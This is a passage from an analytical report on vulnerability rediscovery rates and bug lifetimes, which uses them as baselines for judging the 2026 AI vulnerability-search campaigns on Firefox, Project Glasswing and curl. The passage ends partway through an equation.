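The rediscovery rate, or collision rate, is the share of discovered vulnerabilities that a second party finds independently. Much of the interest in it comes from a policy dispute over whether intelligence agencies should keep vulnerabilities secret so that they can break into computers. Doing so is more dangerous for everyone else if criminals or foreign agencies are likely to find the same vulnerabilities. The rate also matters for judging AI systems because it is the nearest thing to a record of what a second human searcher would have found.

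### Numerator, denominator and window

To calculate the rate, one needs a set of vulnerabilities that somebody has found, a rule for what counts as a second discovery, and a time limit $T$:

$$r(T) = \frac{\text{vulnerabilities in the set that someone else finds within } T}{\text{all vulnerabilities in the set}}.$$

In the notation of the frog example, the rediscovery rate is $m/n_1$, the overlap divided by the first catch. It is easy to mistake for the chance that a searcher finds a bug picked at random from the whole program. In the invented program with 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones, each searcher found 59 bugs and they shared 25, so the rediscovery rate was 42%, but each searcher had only a 5.9% chance of finding a randomly picked bug. The rediscovery rate is higher because it covers only bugs that somebody has already found, and most of those are easy.

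The program with two specialists shows the opposite problem. Their rediscovery rate was under 4% (8 of 210 finds), although each had a 40% chance of finding any given bug in its own half of the program.

The time limit alone can change the figure enormously. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, studied 207 exploits that a private group developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart consider the collection fairly similar to what a government with advanced hacking skills might hold. They imagined an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and discards every exploit whose vulnerability someone else has made public. Their collision rate is the median share discarded per interval.

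The rate was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. With monthly checks it was zero, because in most months nobody disclosed any of the vulnerabilities in the stock. Over the whole 14 years, about 40% of the vulnerabilities became public. Ablon and Bogart warn that people who argue about the overlap rarely state their interval, and that they could "prove" nearly any result by choosing one.

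Even the yearly figure depends on how one calculates it. The same report estimates that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average. If the risk is constant, as that estimate assumes, about 13.5% of exploits would become public each year, more than twice the headline collision rate. The two calculations use different subsets of the exploits, since the survival estimate leaves out those whose fate was unclear. The collision rate is also a median, so a few years with unusually many collisions have little effect on it.

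### What counts as a second discovery

Measuring rediscovery also requires deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw and whether the finders worked independently. In a 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment tried to do this with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit more than one reporter. Ozment was replying to Eric Rescorla, who had argued that hunting for flaws to fix them does little good because two people so rarely find the same one.

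Joint credit can mean that the finders worked together, so Ozment looked for confirmation of independent discovery in the reporters' public write-ups or asked them by email. Of the 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. Microsoft credited nobody for another 106 vulnerabilities, presumably because its own staff had found them or somebody had published them first. Including these lowers the rate to 4.9%.

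Twelve years later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) assembled a much larger set of vulnerabilities from the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. In the first version of *Taking Stock*, from July 2017, they reported that at least two parties had independently found 15 to 20% of the vulnerabilities within a year. This was far above RAND's 5.76%, and critics objected within days.

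The problem was that the paper treated the label "duplicate" as evidence of a second discovery. Developers put this label on a report when it describes a problem already on file. Chrome supplied nearly four fifths of the sample, and Google tests it with ClusterFuzz, a fuzzing system that files reports automatically. One coding mistake can crash a program in many different ways, so ClusterFuzz could report the same bug repeatedly.

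One critic reviewed the 468 of 3,397 Chrome records that had duplicates and concluded that most were repeats from automated systems. Only about 45 looked like real rediscoveries, which would lower Chrome's rediscovery rate from 13.8% to 1.3%. Critics also pointed out that when several bugs share a CVE number, two people who found different bugs can appear to have found the same one.

Before the end of July, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, accepted that the Chrome labels had misled them, because some duplicates came from ClusterFuzz and others were repeat reports by one person. They also withdrew the first version's suggestion that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be secret US National Security Agency vulnerabilities that other people had rediscovered. They now called this a thought experiment at best.

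Their first recount put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 6 to 9%, and the revised paper of October 2017 put it at 10.8%. For the revision, they checked the duplicates by hand, counted only those found by two different parties, and kept only flaws in the stable release that ordinary users run. This cut Chrome's rediscovered flaws from 468 to 195, but it also cut the sample to 1,798 flaws, so the rate fell by only three percentage points. The revised rate for all four products was 12.7%, or 340 of 2,679. Android had the highest rate at 21.9%, followed by Firefox at 14.0%, Chrome at 10.8%, and OpenSSL at 3.5%.

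Estimates for one browser therefore ranged from 1.3% to 13.8%, depending on what people counted. Some of the disagreement is about what should count. The October version still counts a bug as rediscovered if ClusterFuzz found it and an outsider then reported it. Herr and colleagues argue that Google is a party like any other, and that attackers can run fuzzers too. That's a good argument about whether a secret will stay secret, but it's less convincing about what people can find, because when two fuzzers hit the same bug, we learn only that the bug was easy for fuzzers.

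The records also leave out some rediscoveries. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the case is missing from the count. OpenSSL had two recorded duplicates among 57 flaws, and one more would have raised its rate from 3.5% to 5.3%. Even those two count as duplicates only because Herr and colleagues read "&" between two names as independent discovery and "and" as collaboration.

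Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the same two browsers again with more data and more careful cleaning. They collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They removed repeat reports by the same person and cases where Mozilla had only opened a fuller report of a flaw already on file.

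In Chromium, 15.4% of the remaining reports were duplicates. The share of vulnerabilities found more than once was lower, partly because one vulnerability can have several duplicate reports. It was 8.6% for vulnerabilities in stable releases and 4.3% for those that affected only development releases, which are early versions used mostly by testers. In Firefox, those shares were 9.3% for stable releases and 12.4% for development releases.

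| Study | Vulnerabilities in the set | Who counts as a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a credited finder, 2002–2004 | Another credited reporter | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's exploits, 2002–2016 | Anyone who made the flaw public | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, October version | Mostly high-severity and critical flaws in four products | Any other party, including the vendor's fuzzers | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% to 21.9% by product |
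| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium and Firefox flaws of any severity | Any other reporter, including the vendor | 4.3% to 12.4% by browser and release |

### Reports stop when a fix ships

Only one of these studies could watch for rediscoveries over many years. People have little reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has published a fix, so bug trackers and bulletins mostly record rediscoveries made between the first report and the fix. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this period could be as short as seven days for open-source projects.

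The length of that period probably affects the rate a good deal, because a slow fix gives other people more time to report the flaw. Ozment says that Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months. But it took more than 90 days to patch eight of the 14 flaws with several finders, and more than two years to patch one of them.

A rediscovery rate "within a year" is hard to interpret because a flaw that Google fixes in a week stays in the denominator for the whole year, although nobody has any reason to report it after the fix. According to Herr and colleagues, the rate for Android was 13.9% one month after the first report, 20.2% after three months and 21.9% after a year. For Chrome, it was 6.9% after one month and 10.2% after a year. Growth in these rates may slow because the remaining flaws are hard to find, but it would also slow if developers had already fixed most of the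 flaws.

Atefi and colleagues corrected for this by calculating a separate rate for each day and dividing only by the vulnerabilities that were still unfixed. For Chromium, the chance that someone rediscovers an unfixed flaw on day $t$ after the first report is roughly

$$0.01\,t^{-0.70},$$

which is about 1% on the first day and 0.09% on the thirtieth.

This daily chance would stay the same if all flaws were equally easy to find and people searched at a steady pace. Its steep fall suggests a mixture of a small number of easy flaws that somebody else soon finds and a larger number that can stay hidden for a long time. The fall could also mean that the same event, such as a new release, sends several people to the same code at once. Atefi and colleagues considered whether bug hunters wait to report a flaw until it reaches the stable release and earns a bigger reward, but they found that the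 browsers' rules did not offer more for flaws in stable releases.

RAND's figures avoid the problem of early fixes because the private group kept its finds secret and the flaws stayed in place for years, but the figures have other gaps. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because programmers happen to rewrite the code. Nobody can rediscover a flaw removed this way. The method also counts a second discovery only if it becomes public, so it misses adversaries who find the same flaw and keep it secret. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of secret stockpiles worry most about these adversaries.

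### Where people look

The rates differ partly because some searchers rarely look for the same things. In RAND's comparison of a private group with people who publish their finds, Ablon and Bogart suggest that the two use different techniques and want different kinds of bugs. The private group needed flaws it could turn into working exploits, whereas bug trackers contain many flaws of little use to an attacker. Even people working on the same browser tend to report different flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that Google's own reports on Chromium most often concerned reads or writes beyond the end of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it.

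Severe flaws can be rediscovered more or less often than milder ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug reports, told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level below, which would make sense if the worst flaws are harder to find. But Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical flaws more often than moderate ones in both browsers, perhaps because critical flaws earn larger rewards and so attract more searchers.

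A comparison of Chromium's stable and development releases shows the effect of crowding. During the study, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases and 198 reported flaws in development releases. The average flaw stayed unfixed for 81 days in stable releases and 12 days in development releases. So flaws in stable releases had about 6.5 times as many people looking for them, for about 6.5 times as long.

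If flaws in development and stable releases were equally catchable, the catchability formula and the 4.3% rediscovery rate for development releases would imply a rate of roughly 85% for stable ones. The actual rate was 8.6%. The calculation is crude because headcount is a poor measure of effort and averages hide a lot of variation. But the gap is large enough to support Atefi and colleagues' explanation that people find and fix the easy flaws during development and leave harder ones for the stable release. The flaws in stable releases were therefore probably harder to find, even though they were rediscovered more often.

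People also follow each other in choosing where to look. Ozment lists several reasons two people might find the same flaw at about the same time. They may use similar tools, or they may both be testing popular products for a newly discovered type of mistake. Sometimes researchers target a whole category of software. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries, after some of them noticed that such libraries handled image files badly.

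Exploit developers described the same habit to Ablon and Bogart. One compared it to children's football, where one child runs towards the ball and all the others follow. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used a flaw in font handling. After this became known, so many researchers searched font code that they practically wiped out that class of bug. Experienced developers are wary of even mentioning which code they are studying, because a hint that a library contains a flaw can be enough for a competitor to find it.

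Such finds are not really independent, so they make the rediscovery rate higher than it would be for people working in isolation. But they are useful evidence of which flaws people are able to find. Before Stuxnet, people were capable of finding the flaws in font code, but few had thought to look there. Someone who measured the rediscovery rate of font flaws a year earlier would probably have found it low, and would have been wrong to conclude that the flaws were beyond human ability.

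### A baseline for AI finds

People found most of the vulnerabilities in these studies, so those flaws were within human reach. (Fuzzers found some of the browser flaws.) For about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities, the records show no second discovery. So when an AI system finds a flaw that no person has reported, the lack of a human report is weak evidence of deep insight, because most flaws that one person finds have no recorded discovery by anyone else.

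Ablon and Bogart say that their low rediscovery rate could mean that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are very hard to find. We can't use the rate to tell which explanation is right without some measure of how many people searched the same code, which nobody records.

It is more informative to compare how often people independently rediscover the AI system's finds with how often they rediscover each other's, in the same software and over the same length of time. If the rates are similar, the AI system is probably finding the same sort of flaw as people do. If people rediscover the AI system's finds much less often, those flaws are either harder to find or in places where people don't look.

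The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found show how many cases and how much time this would take. If they were as easy to rediscover as earlier flaws in stable releases of Firefox, 9.3% of which drew a second report, and Mozilla took as long to fix them as it used to, about 74 days on average, then around 25 should have drawn a second report. Finding no second reports would be strong evidence that these flaws were different. But if Mozilla fixed them within days, so that each had only a 1% chance of a second report, we would expect about three, and there would be a 7% chance of none even if the flaws were ordinary.

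Fixing vulnerabilities quickly protects users, but it removes most of the evidence about what other people would have found. By 2026, the second person to report a flaw may be using the same AI model as the first, in which case the duplicate report is little evidence of human ability. No responsible vendor would run the cleanest test, which would be to leave hundreds of known flaws in a popular browser for a year and count how many of them people found without AI.

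## What the age of a vulnerability says about its difficulty

Very old vulnerabilities look like an accidental version of that test, but their age alone doesn't show that they were extremely hard to see. These flaws sat in widely used programs for decades, and nobody reported them. One that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, for instance, had been there for 27 years. Going unreported for that long suggests that a flaw is hard to see only if people were examining the code all along, and we can't tell from the flaw's age whether they were.

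### Dating a bug

A bug's lifetime runs from when it is introduced into the code to when it is discovered or repaired. The repair is easy to date because most projects use a version control system, such as git, that records the date of every change. To date the introduction, researchers usually look up which earlier change last touched each line that the repair modified. This often gives several candidate changes from different years.

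An earlier study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson used the most recent candidate, which gives a minimum lifetime. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins and found that it underestimated the average lifetime by 347 days. Their own method, which takes a weighted average of the candidate dates, overestimated it by 117 days. It is much less accurate for single bugs, with errors that had a standard deviation of more than 900 days when the average lifetime was 1,248 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

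Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, compared the earliest and latest releases that could have introduced each vulnerability. The two releases were the same for only 38% of OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 44% of Firefox ones. One OpenBSD fix deleted a 64-line function, of which 63 lines first shipped in version 6.2 and one in version 4.5. OpenBSD releases a new version about every six months, so the flaw was either a few months old or more than eight years old.

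Some bugs can't be traced to a single date because they were introduced over several changes. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, it takes at least four changes, on average, to introduce a vulnerability. The recorded history can also be incomplete. Linux moved to git in 2005, so older bugs appear to date from the first git entry. In a table from the Linux news site LWN, *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, 368 references in later fixes point to 11 changes in the first release of the git era. Most of those references probably point to the import of the older code.

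### How long vulnerabilities last

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced by hand the origins of 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the study's starting point, which is unsurprising because 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since then. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 2020 and found shorter lifetimes. They used the latest candidate date for a vulnerability's introduction, whereas Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest when in doubt, which helps explain the difference.

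Alexopoulos and colleagues covered 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. The average age of a vulnerability ranged from 2.1 years for Chromium to 8.7 years for tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whose developers often tag a fix with the change that introduced the bug. Only 158 of Qu's 125,183 records carry a CVE number, so these are mostly ordinary bugs.

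RAND's figure of 6.9 years is often quoted beside these, but it measures the time from a flaw's first private discovery to its public disclosure, as Defense Daily explained. It leaves out however long the flaw had existed before it was discovered.

| Study | Sample | Start of the lifetime | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | 87 flaws already in OpenBSD 2.3 | Release of version 2.3 | Median of at least 2.6 years |
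| Shi, Zou and colleagues | 263 OpenBSD flaws, 1998–2020 | Release with the latest candidate change | Median of 1.3 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 flaws in 11 projects | Weighted average of candidate dates | Mean of 4.1 years, median of 3.0 |
| Qu | About 124,000 Linux bugs | Change named in the repair | Mean of 2.1 years, median of 0.7 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 privately held exploits | Private discovery | Mean of 6.9 years |

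All of these except RAND's include only bugs that somebody found and reported or fixed. A bug that is still hidden has no measured lifetime, so the hardest bugs are missing. RAND's method allows for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. RAND found that a quarter became public within about 1.5 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart looked for characteristics that predicted a long or short life and found none that were statistically significant, probably because they had too few cases.

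### How many old bugs to expect by chance

The catchability formula also tells us how many bugs should reach a given age. If searchers spend $e$ units of effort a year on some code, a bug with catchability $p$ escapes them for $t$ years with probability $(1-p)^{et}$. For small $p$, this is very close to

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}, \qquad h = \text{effort per year} \times \text{catchability}.$$

(The $e$ in $S(t)$ is the mathematical constant.) The number $h$ is called the hazard, and the average lifetime is $1/h$.

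Suppose there are 10,000 bugs, all equally easy to find, with an average lifetime of four years. After 27 years, the number still undiscovered should be about

$$10{,}000 \times e^{-27/4} \approx 12.$$

These 12 bugs are no harder to find than the other 9,988. They have lasted this long only by luck, and each has the same 22% chance of being found in its 28th year as it had in its first. Anyone who hears only about these 12 will get a misleading idea of how hard they were to find.

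How surprising an old bug is depends heavily on the size of the starting population. With 100 bugs instead of 10,000, we'd expect 0.12 survivors, and a 27-year-old bug would be surprising. OpenBSD seems to lie in between. Reports of flaws from version 2.3 fell from 58 in the first half of Ozment and Schechter's study to 28 in the second. A constant hazard of about 0.19 a year would produce that fall and leave about 26 flaws in late 2005, which matches the removal estimate. By spring 2026, we'd expect about 0.5 flaws to remain, with a roughly 40% chance of at least one. One survivor would therefore be unremarkable even if all the flaws were equally easy to find, but half a dozen would be hard to explain. This is only a rough guide, because Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit their data well.

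### Neglected code and hard bugs

Hazards differ between bugs. If every bug in Qu's data had the same constant hazard, an average lifetime of 2.1 years would imply a median of about 1.5 years, and fewer than 1% of the bugs would last more than ten years. The actual median was 0.7 years, and 4.2% lasted more than ten. Short and long lifetimes are both more common than a single hazard would predict, as one would expect from a mixture of hazards.

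A low hazard can result from little search effort or low catchability, and Qu's figures seem to show both effects. Bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, against 1.4 years for graphics code. Qu suggests that niche code gets less testing, while graphics code has dedicated fuzzing. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years. Null-pointer errors, where a program uses an address that points to nothing, are usually much easier to trigger and lasted 2.2 years.

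Alexopoulos and colleagues are more sceptical that vulnerabilities differ in difficulty. In their data, some types of vulnerability lasted longer than others overall, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. The types that lasted longer overall were more common in projects where all flaws lasted longer. They conclude that the results are consistent with all vulnerabilities in a project being equally hard to find.

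I don't think that conclusion is well supported, because the six categories are very broad and each could contain both easy and hard flaws. Linux flaws involving simultaneous operations did have the longest average lifetime, 5.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for failures to check input, but the sample was too small or too noisy to confirm the difference. An exponential curve also fits the lifetimes well up to about 14 years. But average lifetimes differ by a factor of four between projects, so flaws can't all have the same hazard, or rate of discovery. A mixture of hazards produces more old bugs than an exponential curve predicts, while the limited age of the code removes some, and the two effects may partly cancel.

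Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 bugs still have an average lifetime of four years, but the other 1,000 have a tenth of the hazard. After 27 years, about 11 of the first group and 509 of the second remain. A very old bug is almost certain to come from the low-hazard group, so the popular inference is partly right. But the number of survivors is the same whether the 1,000 bugs got a tenth of the attention or were ten times harder to find.

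### Why a first sweep turns up old bugs

Suppose somebody searches all the code evenly, with as much effort as the well-searched part normally gets in 12 years. They then fix what they found and repeat the search. The table shows what happens to the 509 low-hazard survivors in each case.

| Why the bugs survived | Found in the first sweep | Found in the second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs in neglected code | 484 | 24 |
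| Hard bugs in well-searched code | 132 | 98 |

The first sweep finds many 27-year-old bugs in both cases, without requiring any new ability. The second sweep is more informative because it finds far fewer neglected bugs but still finds hard ones at nearly the same rate.

Earlier tools also uncovered old vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues quote a Linux developer who said in 2010 that most of the holes then being disclosed were "ancient vulnerabilities" found by new static analysis tools. Among the vulnerabilities in their study with known origins, four of the five longest-lived were memory flaws in Linux that had lasted around 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. The fuzzer syzkaller found two of these four, both in drivers for USB devices. So a flaw can survive for over a decade in one of the world's most widely used programs even when a tool with no understanding of the code can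 find it.

A single fuzzing sweep doesn't find every flaw. A researcher reported a batch of Linux USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019. A team then used a different fuzzer to find more in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively. Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected the average age of memory flaws in Linux to jump when modern fuzzing arrived and then fall, but they saw neither. This may be partly because most of the bugs syzkaller found never received a CVE number.

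Even an old bug with an unusual trigger may take little work to expose once someone runs the right test. Qu describes a fault in Linux's network filtering code that lasted from 2006 to 2025 and could stop the system from cleaning up after a container. A developer could reproduce it by running a stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes. That figure leaves out the work of choosing the test, so it understates the difficulty, as does the $50 cost of one successful AI run.

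### Whether searching uses up the supply

The number of old bugs a new searcher should expect to find also depends on how far earlier searchers have depleted the supply. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) argued that there was little evidence of any depletion. If there was none, publishing flaws would help attackers exploit them without noticeably reducing the number left to find.

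Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities found each quarter in four operating systems and saw no statistically significant decline in any of them. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years at best. Rescorla thought the most likely explanation was that people rediscover a few obvious flaws and leave a large number of others almost untouched.

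Ozment and Schechter responded to this by studying OpenBSD, and found that reports of its original flaws had halved. They chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard on security, so if its flaws showed no depletion, those in other systems presumably wouldn't either. By the same reasoning, depletion in OpenBSD is weak evidence of depletion elsewhere.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have led to more fixes, or more flaws may have required more people. Either way, the number of fixes is a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

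Later studies are mixed. Shi, Zou and colleagues found that known vulnerabilities per line of code declined in both OpenBSD and Firefox. They acknowledge that recent releases look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities at repair rose by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that flaws were ageing along with the code than that developers were running out of new flaws and clearing up old ones. The latter should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed roughly exponential.

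Alexopoulos and colleagues found a hopeful sign in Chromium, where the average age of the code rose faster than the age of the flaws people found in it. The oldest code may have become nearly free of vulnerabilities, or it may be that nobody was looking there. They doubt the second explanation because they don't believe people search old code very differently from even older code, but they have no direct measure of where people searched.

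In Qu's analysis from January 2026, the share of Linux bugs found within a year rises from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 31% for 2014 and 69% for 2022. The 0% figure, which makes the progress look dramatic, comes from the method. LWN's table shows no tagged fixes in any release up to 2.6.37, at the start of 2011, so a bug introduced and fixed in 2010 could not appear in Qu's data.

The later percentages are also too high, because they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. Even if the average lifetime had stayed at four years, the share apparently found within a year would have risen from about 23% for 2014 to 38% for 2022. The actual rise was steeper, so some of the improvement may be real. But 6.5% of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025 were more than ten years old, so two decades of searching had not exhausted the old bugs in Linux before the surge of 2026. This fits fairly well with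 Rescorla's picture of a few obvious flaws and a large, slowly shrinking remainder.

### When age is informative

In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006), Steve Christey of MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, suggested judging a product by how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complex the remaining flaws were, rather than by its history of bugs. The same criteria apply to a single old bug.

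Suppose that a competent reviewer has a 50% chance of catching an ordinary flaw and a 1% chance of catching a hard one, and that we initially think a given flaw is equally likely to be either. If the flaw survives five independent reviews of the exact function that contains it, the odds that it is hard rise to about 30 to 1. Another 27 years in which nobody opens the file would not change those odds. If we instead think that ordinary flaws in that code initially outnumber hard ones by 30 to 1, the same five reviews only bring the odds to about 1 to 1.

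The reviews are also weaker evidence of difficulty if the reviewers all tended to overlook the same things. Rescorla's example is more persuasive than age alone. Several flaws in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, came from the original SSH code, and the OpenSSH team's audits had missed them. So we know that people with relevant expertise had searched the program for security problems, although we don't know how carefully they read the flawed lines.

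Records of which code human reviewers have read are rare. Fuzzing tools can log which lines their inputs reached, but version control stores only changes, so someone who reads a function and notices nothing leaves no record. An evaluator can still check whether anyone had fixed a different flaw within a few lines of the old vulnerability, because that person had probably read that code with security in mind.

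## What large AI search campaigns found, and how much spending explains

The AI search campaigns of 2026 left much better records than human reviewers did. Companies have published how many flaws the models found, in which products, and how severe they were, but much less about the search effort involved. A new campaign also usually uses both a new model and a bigger budget, so the counts rarely show whether effort or catchability rose.

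### Firefox

Mozilla has been scanning Firefox with AI models since February 2026. It first used Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that first evaluation. According to Mozilla, a single bug like these would have been a red alert in 2025.

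Applied to these two catches, the removal estimate gives

$$N_0 = \frac{22^2}{22 - 271} \approx -1.9,$$

or about minus two bugs. As with the yearly CVE counts, the formula breaks down because the two searches were not equal. A second catch 12 times as large means that effort or catchability rose, or both. (New bugs could also have entered the code in between, but hardly 250 of them in two releases.)

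Doubling the effort can at most double the number of finds, so the product of effort and catchability must have risen at least twelvefold. It may have risen far more. If finds grew as slowly as Böhme and Falk saw with fuzzers, each doubling of effort would add at most about 22 bugs, and finding another 271 would take more than 12 doublings, or about 5,000 times the effort.

Spending could plausibly have risen twelvefold, but a 5,000-fold rise is hard to believe. Spending alone could explain the jump if Opus 4.6 had barely started on the code or read only part of it, but probably not if it had already worked through the same files. The harness also improved, which makes it harder to isolate the model's own contribution.

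Mozilla found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If both conclusions are right, the model can find the same bugs as the best researchers, and its advantage is finding them faster and more cheaply. The Firefox campaign would then be an example of broad search by a very capable model.

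The first conclusion is harder to support than it looks. Testing it requires counting how many of the bugs people found in Firefox the model missed, and Mozilla's announcement gives no such count. The conclusion is also partly about categories of bugs, and a model could find many bugs that use memory the program has already released but still miss the hardest ones of that type.

Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability in software as modular as Firefox, although it warns in a footnote that this could change if AI writes more of the code and makes it too complex for people to follow. It also expects defenders will eventually be able to find all the bugs, since their number is finite. A third search with the same model and budget would be a fair first test of that, because it should find far fewer than 271 bugs if Mozilla is right.

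### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how it grew. It began on 7 April with 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, plus more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. IBM joined in May and about 150 others in June. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

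Within about a month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, most still undisclosed. That total comes from the company that sells the model, but according to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 model findings they assessed.

Public records will take a long time to reflect these findings. By early November, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws. A security firm had reviewed another 1,871 reports before they went out, and maintainers had fixed 464 of those flaws.

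Epoch AI looked for the campaign's effect in the public catalogue. In June 2026 it found that 21 large organisations had disclosed 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

Epoch AI could not rule out spending as the cause, partly because of the Glasswing credits. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, added more money. If partners had spent all $100 million in Glasswing credits in the first month, they would have used about $10,000 for each of the 10,000 flaws. The real figure must be lower, but without it we can't say whether Mythos Preview found more flaws per dollar than earlier models.

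Epoch AI's reviewers could also draw on public accounts from several partners. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. This claim is about speed, and it covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud division said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had found more to strengthen in some of the division's best-tested code. That is closer to a claim about reach, but Amazon gave no numbers.

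Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Both can greatly affect the cost of a campaign. Suppose that checking one report takes $500 of an engineer's time. If one report in ten is real, each real flaw costs $5,000 to confirm. If nine in ten are real, it costs about $560. The same engineers could then confirm nine times as many real flaws in the same time, even if the new model found the same flaws as the old one.

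### curl

The results were very different for curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It is one of the most heavily audited codebases, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and produced four false positives. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools.

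Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. If so, much of the model's success elsewhere may have come from searching code that no AI tool had searched before. But there may also have been little left in curl to find. In that case, even a searcher with much deeper insight would have found almost nothing, and curl would be a poor test for telling deep insight from broad search.

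Stenberg's later remarks make the second explanation less likely. Lbath and colleagues report that in 2025 he found most reports to curl invalid, and only about 5% proved real. In October 2026 he described a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly of low- and medium-severity flaws. Some of those flaws may be in code that curl's developers added after the Mythos scan, but if many were already there, the model missed flaws that other searchers found. Lbath and colleagues also list Stenberg among those who doubt that fixing bugs one by one will ever exhaust them, while Mozilla takes the opposite view.

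The share of correct reports was also far lower in curl, at one in five, than the 90.6% that independent firms confirmed overall. Five reports are too few to conclude much from, but I would expect some drop, because a model that raises the same number of false alarms everywhere will be right less often where real bugs are scarce. Accuracy therefore depends on the code as well as the model, and a high rate of confirmed reports may partly reflect how many bugs the code had.

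The contrast between curl and Firefox fits the spending explanation fairly well. Human experts and fuzzers had searched both programs for years, but AI tools had been searching Firefox for only a couple of months when Mythos Preview arrived. But curl is also far smaller than Firefox, so we would expect fewer finds there anyway.

### Firms with and without access

Mosk's November 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to measure what access to Mythos Preview added. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Chinese firms are a useful comparison group because Anthropic's terms had barred them from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing later. They did have access to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which were weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

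The main equation is

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it},$$

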